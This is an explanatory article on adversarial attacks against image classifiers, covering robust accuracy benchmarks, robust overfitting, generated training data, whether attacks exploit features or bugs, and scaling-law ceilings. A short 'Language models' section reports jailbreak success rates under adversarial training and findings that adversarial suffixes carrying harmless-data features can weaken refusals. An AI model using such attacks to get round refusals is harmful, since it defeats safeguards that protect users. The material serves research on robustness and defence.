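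A modified version of the Bartoldson network, called MeanSparse, has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. But an attack adapted to the modification lowers this to 73.10%, so the leaderboard ranks the network second.

For ImageNet at 4/255, Bunzel reports that the leaderboard's best result is 62.12%, also for a MeanSparse network. That figure comes from AutoAttack alone, so an adapted attack might lower it too. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% by training a network with a billion weights on more than a billion captioned images from the web.

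The table shows these results as attack success rates among images the model classified correctly before the attack. It also includes CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, for which the highest robust accuracy listed on RobustBench is much lower.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Network | No attack | Under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 49.5% |
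| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% | 21.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Leaderboard's top entry | 75.22% | 42.66% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% | 46.5% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21.2% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% | 15.4% |

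Wu and colleagues' networks have the highest robust accuracy on both CIFAR datasets, but only because they classify more images correctly before any attack. Attacks on those correctly classified images succeed slightly more often than they do against the leaderboard's top entries. The feature account is about the images an attacker can flip, so the 2024 CIFAR-10 result is still the better one for judging it.

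The ImageNet rates are not directly comparable with the others, because the budget is half as large.

### Larger budgets and other norms

On any given network, attack success cannot fall as the budget grows, since the attacker may still use every smaller change. Retraining the network for the larger budget doesn't prevent success from rising. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained CIFAR-10 networks with a fast, single-step method, each with a different budget. AutoAttack succeeded on 14% of the initially correct images at 2/255, 47% at 8/255 and 55% at 12/255. Clean accuracy fell from 89% to 71%, so the networks trained with larger budgets gave up useful patterns and were still easier to attack.

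Wang and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks under norms they had not used in training. One was the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. Their ℓ1 budget of 75 let an attacker change 75 values across the full brightness range, while the training budget allowed no value to change by more than 4/255.

| Network, trained only for ℓ∞ | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
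| Swin-B, trained on ImageNet | 26% | 37% | 69% |
| Wang and colleagues' largest | 15% | 16% | 44% |

The table gives attack success rates, again among initially correct images. The larger network resists ℓ2 attacks almost as well as the ℓ∞ attacks it was trained against, but ℓ1 attacks succeed nearly three times as often. This is compatible with the feature account, because a small, high-contrast detail may survive any change of up to 4/255 per value and still disappear when an attacker changes a few pixels by a large amount. Such a detail is robust to ℓ∞ attacks but not to ℓ1 attacks, so training against ℓ∞ attacks did not penalise the network for using it.

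### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, showed that after a certain point in adversarial training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. They named this robust overfitting and found it on several datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In standard training, by contrast, training for too long usually does little harm to test accuracy.

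Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) give a typical example in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*. Their CIFAR-10 network's robust test accuracy peaked at 47.8% after 108 of 200 passes through the training images, then fell to 42.5% by the end. The drop was smaller when they trained with a budget of 2/255.

The simplest remedy is to stop early, by testing the network on held-out images during training and keeping the most robust version. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping alone matched the gains of nearly all the improved training methods published since PGD training. Leaderboard results are consistent with this. Their network has 53.42% robust accuracy, compared with 53.08% for the method of Zhang, Xing and colleagues, which changes the training loss. The comparison is not exact, because Rice and colleagues' network is larger.

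### What more data has changed

Early stopping limits the damage but doesn't teach the network anything new. Since 2021, the largest gains on CIFAR-10 have come from generated images. Researchers train an image generator on the CIFAR-10 training set, use it to produce millions of new images in the same ten classes, and use those images for adversarial training.

The leaderboard has four entries that use the same network design, WideResNet-70-16, trained with different numbers of generated images. The best is from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang et al., 2023). The fourth column is the boundary error, the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

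| Generated images | No attack | Under attack | Flipped | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% | 28.15% | 33.0% |
| 1 million | 88.54% | 64.20% | 24.34% | 27.5% |
| 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% | 22.64% | 25.5% |
| 50 million, better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% | 22.56% | 24.2% |

The first million generated images made the network much harder to attack. The better generator raised robust accuracy by another 4.6 points, but nearly all of this came from higher clean accuracy, and the attack flipped almost the same number of images as before. The entries also differ in training details, so the comparison is approximate.

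Wu and colleagues varied the proportion of generated images while keeping the network and the length of training fixed, and found a more pronounced version of the same pattern. With only real images, their network had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under PGD. When nine in ten images were generated, the figures were 94.40% and 73.77%. Robust accuracy rose by 17 points, but in both cases the attack turned correct classifications into errors on about 20% of the test images.

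More varied real images seem to help in a way that generated ones don't. When Wang and colleagues trained a large model on ImageNet alone, PGD succeeded on 28% of the images the model had initially classified correctly. When they trained a model with the same architecture for much longer, mostly on web images, PGD succeeded on 18%. In a smaller comparison, they switched to a dataset about ten times larger without training for longer, and robust accuracy rose by only 1.4 points. Longer training may therefore explain a good part of the larger improvement.

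### Why robust learning can need more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning an accurate one, even when a very robust classifier exists. In their main example, the two classes are Gaussian clouds centred on θ and −θ, where θ is a list of d numbers with a typical size of 1. The standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate can be much larger, up to a constant times the fourth root of d.

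Suppose d is 10,000, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A learner sees one example from the +1 class and uses its coordinates as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is the correct value plus noise about five times as large, but the noise mostly cancels over 10,000 coordinates. A new point from the +1 class scores about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

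An attacker who shifts every coordinate by 0.4 against the sign of its weight lowers the score by 0.4 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The noise makes that sum large, about 40,700, so the score falls by about 16,300 and accuracy drops to around 1%. If the learner averages ten examples instead, the weights contain much less noise, so the same attack lowers the score by only about 6,000 and accuracy stays above 99.9%.

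In general, one example is enough for high clean accuracy, while robustness to an ℓ∞ budget of ε takes roughly ε²√d examples, up to constant factors. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any learning method does hardly better than guessing under attack.

The result depends on the data. In the second example, every coordinate is +1 or −1, and rounding each one to the nearer value removes the attacker's changes, so robustness needs no extra training data. Photographs resemble neither example, so the theorem makes a shortage of data a plausible cause of successful attacks but doesn't show how much of their success it explains.

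### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues propose a more specific explanation for robust overfitting. Some classes share robust features, as cars and trucks share wheels. Wheels help a network tell a car from the eight other CIFAR-10 classes, but they also raise the score for "truck". Early in adversarial training, the network learns such features because they reduce the loss. Later, the loss is small enough for the raised "truck" score to matter, so the network stops using wheels and relies on features that only cars have, such as the shape of the roof.

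To measure this, they took the attacked test images of each class and averaged how much each number in the network's representation contributed to that class's logit. They then added up the similarities between the classes' lists of averages. A higher total means the network uses more shared features.

| Training budget | Total after 10 passes | Total at most robust version | Total at end | Robust accuracy after 10 passes | Robust accuracy at best | Robust accuracy at end |
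|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

The total rises and falls with robust accuracy at each budget. Results from training with softened labels also fit the explanation. A softened label for a car might give some probability to "truck", so the network is penalised less for using wheels, which trucks also have. Networks trained this way kept their shared features and hardly overfitted.

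But robustness can't depend only on the use of shared features. At every budget, the network used far fewer of them at the end of training than after ten passes, yet it was more robust. The drop in their use might also be a side effect of memorising the training images, and the memorisation might be what does the harm.

The theory is weaker support than it first appears. Wei and colleagues analyse a linear classifier for three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. They prove that above a certain attack budget, adversarial training gives the shared features no weight, even though they would help the correct class outscore a rival under attack.

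The second result compares the correct class with one rival at a time. If every feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, training drops the shared features at budgets above about 0.22. At a budget of 0.25, a classifier without them withstands attack 69% of the time. Giving them full weight raises the chance of beating one particular rival to 76%, but lowers the chance of beating both rivals, which is needed to withstand attack, to 63%. Dropping them makes the classifier more robust in this example, so the case for shared features depends on the experiments with real networks.

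### What a failure to generalise implies

A non-robust feature is a pattern in the data, so an attacker should be able to exploit it on training images as well as on new ones. If a network resists attacks on its training images but fails on test images, the cause is probably something peculiar to the training images. The network may have learned robust features that are faint or missing in some new images, so that a small change to those images can change its prediction. Or it may have memorised noise, as in Lee and Chung's model. In either case, attacks can succeed without the network relying on non-robust features.

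The inference isn't conclusive, because a network could show the same gap if it relied on fragile patterns everywhere but compensated on the training images by memorising them.

The Gaussian example shows how hard it can be to classify such failures. The one-example classifier's score predicts the label of new points, and an attack reverses it, so the score meets the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature. But the attack mostly exploits the noise in one training example, and the same changes lower the score of a classifier trained on a different example by only about 600 out of 10,000. The attack is much closer to an adversarial bug when judged by whether it transfers.

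It is uncertain how much of the remaining attack success comes from poor generalisation. Training on generated images cut the attack success rate against WideResNet-70-16 from 33.0% to 24.2%, so a shortage of data probably explained at least a quarter of the original rate. Wu and colleagues trained on 50 million generated images without stopping early, and their network still set a record, so robust overfitting no longer seems to be the main obstacle. Attacks still succeed on more than a fifth of the images that their network otherwise classifies correctly. More data might reduce this further, though Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling laws predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%.

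Robust networks can also fail to generalise when no small perturbation is involved. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each classifier matched people's choices about 50% of the time. This is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because every choice matched exactly one of the classifiers, so their match rates had to average 50%.

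Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Adversarially trained networks evidently lack some of the features that people use on unfamiliar images. The study doesn't show whether lacking these features makes the networks easier to attack on ordinary photographs.

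### Language models

Developers also use adversarial training to make language models refuse harmful requests, but some attacks still succeed. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, counted a request as a success for the attacker if any one of several attacks on it worked. By that measure, their training brought the success rate below 20%, compared with more than 50% for earlier defences. There is much less evidence on the feature account for language models than for images. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Suffixes May Be Features Too!*, found that text carrying features of harmless data, such as a particular style of answer, could weaken a model's refusals. This suggests that some attacks on language models use meaningful patterns, but the test is looser than the mislabelled-image experiment. The definitions used for images are also hard to apply to language models,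 because text has no agreed equivalent of a perturbation budget and a refusal is not a class label.

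## What do the attacks that still succeed exploit?

AutoAttack makes even the best CIFAR-10 networks misclassify about a fifth of the images they otherwise get right. To learn whether such attacks exploit predictive patterns or bugs, Crawford and colleagues sorted the successful attacks on networks they had trained themselves. They started from Ilyas and colleagues' proposal that attacks transfer between networks because networks trained on the same data learn many of the same non-robust features. If so, an attack on one network that barely affects very similar networks probably doesn't use such a feature.

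### Scoring an attack by its effect on other networks

For each network under attack, Crawford and colleagues trained four more with the same design, data and training method, but different random starting weights. They averaged the four networks' class probabilities, once for the original image and once for the attacked one, and scored the attack by how far the average had moved:

score = JS( average on original image, average on attacked image ) / ρ

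JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two lists of probabilities, p and q. With m as the midpoint of the two lists, it is

JS(p, q) = √( ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ) )

The distance is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists that share no class. The divisor ρ is the typical distance between the four networks' outputs for real images of the two classes involved. Dividing by ρ corrects for confident networks producing larger distances for any pair of images.

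Suppose the four networks give a typical cat photograph a 90% probability of "cat" and 10% of "dog", and a typical dog photograph the reverse. Then ρ is about 0.73. An attack that makes another network classify a cat as a "dog" but leaves these four at 90% "cat" scores 0, so it looks like a bug. An attack that also lowers the four to 10% "cat" scores 1.

Crawford and colleagues support the score with their finding that random flips, crops and colour changes usually undo Nakkiran's bugs, which were made not to transfer, but not ordinary PGD attacks. But the test compares two extremes, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary attack that happens to score 0.08 would be undone as easily as the bugs.

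### The mix at each budget

The table gives results for two ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, one standard-trained and one adversarially trained at 8/255. The attack was targeted PGD with 100 steps. The last three columns give the share of successful attacks that scored below each threshold.

| Network | Budget | Robust accuracy | Below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 51.4% | 64.3% |
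| Standard | 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| Standard | 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 5/255 | 78.8% | 9.0% | 29.8% | 42.8% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 26.1% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 7.5% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 3.5% |

On both networks, the share of bug-like attacks falls as the budget grows. Crawford and colleagues infer that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than altering a feature, and that PGD tends to alter features once the budget is large enough to do so.

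### Same budget or same damage?

At 8/255, 36.6% of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network score below 0.10, compared with 0.2% of those on the standard one. On its own, this comparison suggests that adversarial training removed the non-robust features and left a network full of bugs.

But 8/255 is far more than an attacker needs against a standard-trained network. Crawford and colleagues estimate that a change of about 3/255 is enough, on average, to alter the features the network uses. PGD keeps changing the image beyond that point, which shifts the other four networks' outputs as well. The network still has bugs, because when Crawford and colleagues ran Nakkiran's attack, which looks for them specifically, at 16/255, it produced the attacker's class on 98.1% of images. So the 0.2% describes what PGD tends to find, not what weaknesses the network has.

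It seems fairer to compare attacks that do similar damage. An attack at 1/255 lowers the standard network's accuracy from 94.1% to 66.5%, a loss of 27.6 points. An attack at 8/255 lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 87.8% to 61.6%, a loss of 26.2 points. Now the standard network has the larger share of bug-like attacks, 64.3% to 36.6%. In rough numbers, out of every 100 test images:

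| Network and budget | Bug-like successes | Other successes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 1/255 | 18 | 10 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 10 | 17 |

The standard network also has the larger bug-like share under stronger attacks. At 16/255, the adversarially trained network keeps 14.2% accuracy, and 24.5% of the successful attacks are bug-like. At 3/255, the standard network keeps 3.7% accuracy, and 39.6% of the successful attacks are bug-like. A slightly weaker attack on the standard network would leave its accuracy closer to 14.2% and, going by the table, would have an even larger bug-like share.

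Crawford and colleagues also ran the experiment on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. At 8/255, the bug-like shares of the two networks were almost equal, 10.3% for the standard one and 9.4% for the adversarially trained one. When the attacks did roughly equal damage, the shares were 21.5% for the standard network at 5/255 and 7.0% for the adversarially trained one at 16/255.

Crawford and colleagues conclude that adversarial training both makes features more robust and protects against bugs. The matched comparison supports this conclusion on both datasets, as one would expect if PGD also finds bugs during training. But the protection is incomplete, since more than a third of the attacks that succeed on CIFAR-10 at the training budget still look like bugs.

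The attacks that also affect other networks matter more for the feature account. At 8/255, 63% of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network noticeably affected the other four networks, compared with 91% on SVHN. If the score is a good guide, most of the attacks that still succeed involve patterns that the networks share. The proportion may differ for the leaderboard's best networks, which trained on millions of generated images and probably memorised less.

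### Flattening the loss removes bugs but not fragile features

Crawford and colleagues plotted how the loss changes when random noise is added to attacked images. A bug-like attack sits in a narrow minimum, where a small change in any direction sharply raises the loss for the attacker's class. This would explain why flipping or cropping the image undoes such an attack. The minimum around a high-scoring attack is broad, much like the one around an ordinary photograph.

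It also suggests a way to remove bugs without attacking the training images. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights shift slightly:

min over w of E₍x,y₎ [ max over ‖v‖ ≤ r of L(w + v, x, y) ]

The formula closely resembles the one for adversarial training, but v changes the weights w instead of the image. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* that SAM raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 3.4% to 25.4% at a small ℓ2 budget of 32/255. Clean accuracy rose too, from 76.0% to 78.7%, whereas adversarial training lowered it to 64.2% or less.

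They argue that SAM makes a network learn more robust features, and prove a version of this for a toy model like that of Tsipras and colleagues. The effect they derive is small. SAM multiplies the robust feature's relative weight by about 1 + ⅔r², so a shift of r = 0.1 adds less than 1%. In the same model, adversarial training with a perturbation budget of half the weak features' mean doubles the relative weight.

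Crawford and colleagues tested the claim by sorting the attacks on a SAM-trained network. The bug-like share is again the fraction of successful attacks that score below 0.10.

| Budget | Robust accuracy, standard | Robust accuracy, SAM | Bug-like, standard | Bug-like, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 7.5% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
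| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

On SVHN, SAM almost eliminated bug-like attacks. At 3/255 their share fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and robust accuracy rose from 47.7% to 64.0%.

To measure how fragile each network's features were, Crawford and colleagues used the four comparison networks to compute the smallest change that would fool the network under study, so the change had to work through something the networks shared. On CIFAR-10, the change averaged 0.013 of the brightness range (about 3/255) for both standard training and SAM, and 0.051 (13/255) for adversarial training. On SVHN, the averages were 0.021 for standard training, 0.019 for SAM and 0.045 for adversarial training. SAM therefore left the features as fragile as standard training did, which contradicts Zhang and colleagues' explanation.

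The first row of the table supports the same reading. If the SAM network's clean accuracy was about the same as the standard network's, SAM's whole gain in robustness at 1/255 came from a drop in bug-like successes, which fell from about 18 per 100 test images to about 4, while other successes stayed at 10 or 11.

I think the SAM result is the best evidence that bug-like attacks are a distinct weakness, because a method that leaves the features alone can remove most of them. SAM cut the total number of successful attacks by almost half. *Going Further* (2023) found that attacks computed on SAM-trained networks transfer better to other networks, which could stop the score from counting them as bugs, but that alone should have left the total unchanged.

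### When the score misleads

The score measures how far the other networks' probabilities move, not whether their answers change. Suppose an attack moves the four cat-and-dog networks described earlier from 54% "cat" to 46%. All four may now answer "dog", but the score is only 0.09, so the attack looks like a bug. An attack that moves them from 90% "cat" to 80% gets a higher score, 0.16, even though they still answer "cat". Dividing by ρ corrects for the networks' average confidence but doesn't fix this problem for individual images near the boundary.

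Small budgets mostly flip images of that kind, and small changes affect any network's output less. Weak attacks may therefore look bug-like partly because their budgets are small. This is less of a problem in the matched comparison, where the attacks flip roughly the most vulnerable quarter of the test images for both networks, although the budgets still differ by a factor of eight.

The threshold of 0.10 is arbitrary. At 0.01, only 9.0% of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network at 8/255 count as bug-like. On CIFAR-10, the matched comparison gives the same ordering at thresholds of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. On SVHN, the ordering is the same at 0.05 and 0.10 but reverses at 0.01, where very few attacks on either network count as bug-like (0.2% for the standard network and 0.6% for the adversarially trained one). The SVHN comparison at equal budgets also depends on the threshold: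 at 8/255, the standard network has the smaller bug-like share at 0.05 (0.6% versus 3.9%) but the larger one at 0.10 (10.3% versus 9.4%).

A low score may also come from a real feature that the other four networks happen not to use. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020) found that ten ResNet-34 networks, trained from different random seeds, relied on different parts of the picture to recognise the same cars. If each network has a one-in-three chance of picking up a given feature, four others will all miss it about 20% of the time, and ten others less than 2% of the time. Adding more comparison networks would be an easy improvement.

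Attacks that exploit real features can fail to transfer between models. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes two models that learned different features from the same specially altered data. Both had over 98% accuracy and were easy to attack, but each needed its own perturbation. The two models were of different types, whereas Crawford and colleagues' networks differ only in their starting weights, so failure to transfer should be less of a problem for them.

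Networks that share both their design and their starting weights can still respond differently to the same attack. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues compared such networks in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2021). On one set of photographs, about 20% of targeted single-step attacks that fooled the first network made the second give a different wrong answer. Waseda and colleagues found features of both wrong classes in these images, and conclude that even very similar networks weigh the same non-robust features differently. A network that gives a feature very little weight might not respond to it at all.

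High scores can also be misleading, because the five networks share a design, a training method and a set of training images, and so may share weaknesses that have nothing to do with real photographs. Li and colleagues found that attacks transfer poorly between networks trained by different methods, which suggests that some shared sensitivities come from the method. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, the dense mixture adds almost nothing to accuracy but points the same way in every network, so an attack on it would score high. Adversarially trained networks also memorise noise from particular images, and networks trained on the same images could memorise the same noise. Training the comparison networks on separate photographs would deal with this last problem.

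*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) gives some reassurance about comparing nearly identical networks. It studied ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. Universal attacks, which apply the same change to the pixels of many images, worked almost as well on the other networks as on the one used to create them. Attacks on the networks' hidden layers mostly failed to transfer. So networks may encode their inputs differently and still respond to the same patterns in the pixels. Ordinary attacks may not transfer as well as universal ones, though, because they can exploit a peculiarity of one image, while a universal attack must use something more general.

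The percentages are rough because there are errors in both directions. The ordering at matched damage is more reliable than the claim that 36.6% of the attacks are bugs.

### What attacks on robust networks look like

A high score suggests that networks share a sensitivity, but it doesn't show what that sensitivity is. Transfer between networks of different designs narrows it down a little. *Defense That Attacks* tested adversarially trained ImageNet networks at a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times the usual one. Attacks computed on other adversarially trained networks reduced their accuracy to 13.16% on average, compared with 48.09% for attacks computed on standard-trained networks. When attacks were transferred between standard-trained networks, average accuracy was 32.88%.

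Mądry and colleagues had found the reverse on CIFAR-10, where attacks transferred less well between adversarially trained networks than between networks with standard training. The difference in attack budget may explain the conflict, because in Crawford and colleagues' table, attacks on the adversarially trained network affect nearly identical networks more as the budget grows.

The appearance of the perturbations is a more direct clue. When Tsipras and colleagues ran PGD with very large budgets, the attacked images looked like noisy versions of the originals for standard-trained networks, but often looked like real examples of another class for adversarially trained ones. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) shows the same contrast for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 networks.

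These pictures exaggerate what happens within the training budget. Tsipras and colleagues trained their ℓ∞ CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 4/255 but made the pictures with about 32/255, and for Restricted ImageNet they used fifty times the training budget. They acknowledge that changes this large can change an image's true class.

The gradients are better evidence about small attacks, because PGD follows them at any budget. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the loss gradient at each pixel. The plots showed edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained networks, but looked like noise for standard-trained ones.

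Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, also produces this effect. Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, suggest that this happens because a robust network responds much less to changes that make an image unrealistic than to changes that turn it into another realistic image. The gradient therefore points mostly towards realistic changes, and an attacker who follows it ends up adding something like a dog's muzzle to a cat.

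Networks fitted to brain scans behave in a similar way. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used image networks to predict activity in parts of the visual system. Perturbations computed on standard-trained networks largely failed to shift the predictions of networks with other designs. Perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks changed the image in meaningful ways and also shifted the predictions of other networks.

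*Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found limits to this resemblance. The study compared nearly minimal attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with maps of the parts that people find useful for recognising each object. Attacks on adversarially trained networks matched these maps only moderately, and they changed the background at least as much as the object. Some of the background changes may still exploit useful features, since a background of sky or snow helps to predict what is in front of it.

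If most of the remaining attacks alter visible, predictive patterns, those patterns meet the formal definition of non-robust features whenever a change within the budget can reverse them across the data. They fit Ilyas and colleagues' description less well, because its abstract calls non-robust features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". Springer and colleagues' idea that fragile features are often parts of robust ones would cover both cases. Researchers could test this by grouping the attacks on an adversarially trained network by score and comparing how they look. If the low-scoring attacks are bugs, they should resemble the target class less than the others do.

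## Could attack success ever reach zero?

Attacks on adversarially trained networks tend to add visible pieces of another class, such as a dog's muzzle on a cat. If an attack adds enough of them, the picture may no longer show a cat, and "dog" may be the right answer. A benchmark that scores answers against the original labels still counts this as a successful attack. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how much of the remaining attack success is unavoidable for this reason. They fitted scaling laws to hundreds of training runs and asked people to classify attacked images. Both methods gave a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255.

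### A scaling law with a ceiling

The researchers trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from generators of varying quality, which they measured by FID, a score of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones (0 means no difference). They then fitted a formula for the loss L, which combines performance on clean and attacked test images:

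L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28 / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow. The third is the irreducible error, which would remain for an infinitely large network trained on unlimited images of the same quality. A second fitted formula converts loss to accuracy under PGD:

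robust accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

Their best network has 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million images (some of them repeats) with an FID of about 1.7. The three terms are 0.06, 0.07 and 0.56, so the predicted accuracy is about 73.5%. The network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, which usually gives a figure about one point below this PGD test. According to the laws, the previous record network was also too large for its computing budget. With the same budget, a network less than a third of its size scored 71.59%, compared with the record network's 70.69%.

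Most of the loss in this example is irreducible. With unlimited weights and images from existing generators, the formula levels off at about 84%. The 90% figure requires a perfect generator, with an FID of 0. An alternative formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to the same experiments has an irreducible loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which converts to about 87%. All three figures are extrapolations far beyond any network in the study, so the exact ceiling is uncertain.

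In any case, getting close to zero would require an impractical amount of computation. The researchers estimate that, even with perfect images, matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

Later results have neither confirmed nor refuted the ceiling. Wu and colleagues used a vision transformer instead of the WideResNets behind the scaling laws, but it raised robust accuracy by only 1.3 points, too little to test a ceiling at 84% or 90%.

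### What people see in the attacked images

The best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team classified all of these attacked images, then the clean versions. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, also classified the attacked versions.

On average, the three people got about 64% of the attacked images right, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the clean versions. Assuming they would get the other 7,371 images right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 got 44% of the difficult images right, which gives 85.31% on the same assumption.

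The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters got it right, or if one did with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network, so the attack had apparently produced a recognisable object of another class. The rest showed nothing clear. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

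The close match between 90.46% and the scaling law's 90% is probably partly luck. The 90.46% is people's accuracy on images made to fool one particular network, while the scaling law's figure is a prediction for a hypothetical network. People also misclassified some of the clean versions, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. Nobody attacked the people directly, so 90.46% is not their robust accuracy in the sense used for networks.

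The count of 727 could be too high or too low. Three raters from one team are a small panel, and some images may have been unrecognisable before the attack. On the other hand, the rule for validity is lenient. Suppose an attacked image looks equally like a cat and a dog, and each of the four raters guesses between them. About 69% of the time, at least two will pick the original label and the image will count as valid.

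### Classes that overlap

There is also a mathematical limit on robust accuracy when pictures from different classes are too close together. Suppose a cat picture and a dog picture differ by no more than twice the attacker's budget at any pixel value. The picture halfway between them is then within the budget of both, so an attacker can turn either one into it. A classifier gives only one answer for the halfway picture, so it can't be robustly right about both originals. If the two originals differ by no more than a single budget, the attacker can turn one directly into the other.

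Zhang and Sun (2024) tried to measure this effect in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier could achieve on unaltered inputs. It is above zero whenever the same input can belong to more than one class. To account for an attacker, Zhang and Sun spread each class over the surrounding inputs within the attack budget, which makes the classes overlap more.

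The method works well on a small artificial dataset of two interlocking half-moons, where the exact distributions are known. The Bayes error is 8.54%, and the upper bound on robust accuracy at a budget of 0.15 is 85.72%. A trained network came close, with a certified robust accuracy of 84.24%. This figure is a lower bound on true robust accuracy because it counts only inputs for which a proof rules out every successful attack.

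For CIFAR-10, they estimate that no classifier can exceed 67.49% robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255. The best certified result they cite is 62.84%, consistent with the bound. But the networks of Bartoldson and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues score 73.71% and 74.97% under AutoAttack at 8/255, a budget four times as large and so harder to withstand. AutoAttack can miss successful attacks, so these scores don't strictly disprove the bound. But for the bound to hold, AutoAttack would have to miss attacks on more than 600 of the 10,000 test images even at the larger budget. The bound is much more likely to be wrong.

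The probable cause is that Zhang and Sun estimated the distributions with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every training image and adds the bumps together. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class, spread over 3,072 dimensions, so the smoothing can easily make classes overlap where real photographs don't.

Their formula can also overstate the error when the distributions are known, because it spreads the classes twice. For example, it assigns some unavoidable error to two classes that lie 2.4 attack budgets apart, although a classifier with a boundary halfway between them would resist every permitted attack.

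*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, a follow-up from 2024, considers a weaker goal, in which a classifier only has to withstand most changes within the budget. Overlap still limits accuracy, but only as much as it would if the classifier had to withstand every change within a much smaller budget.

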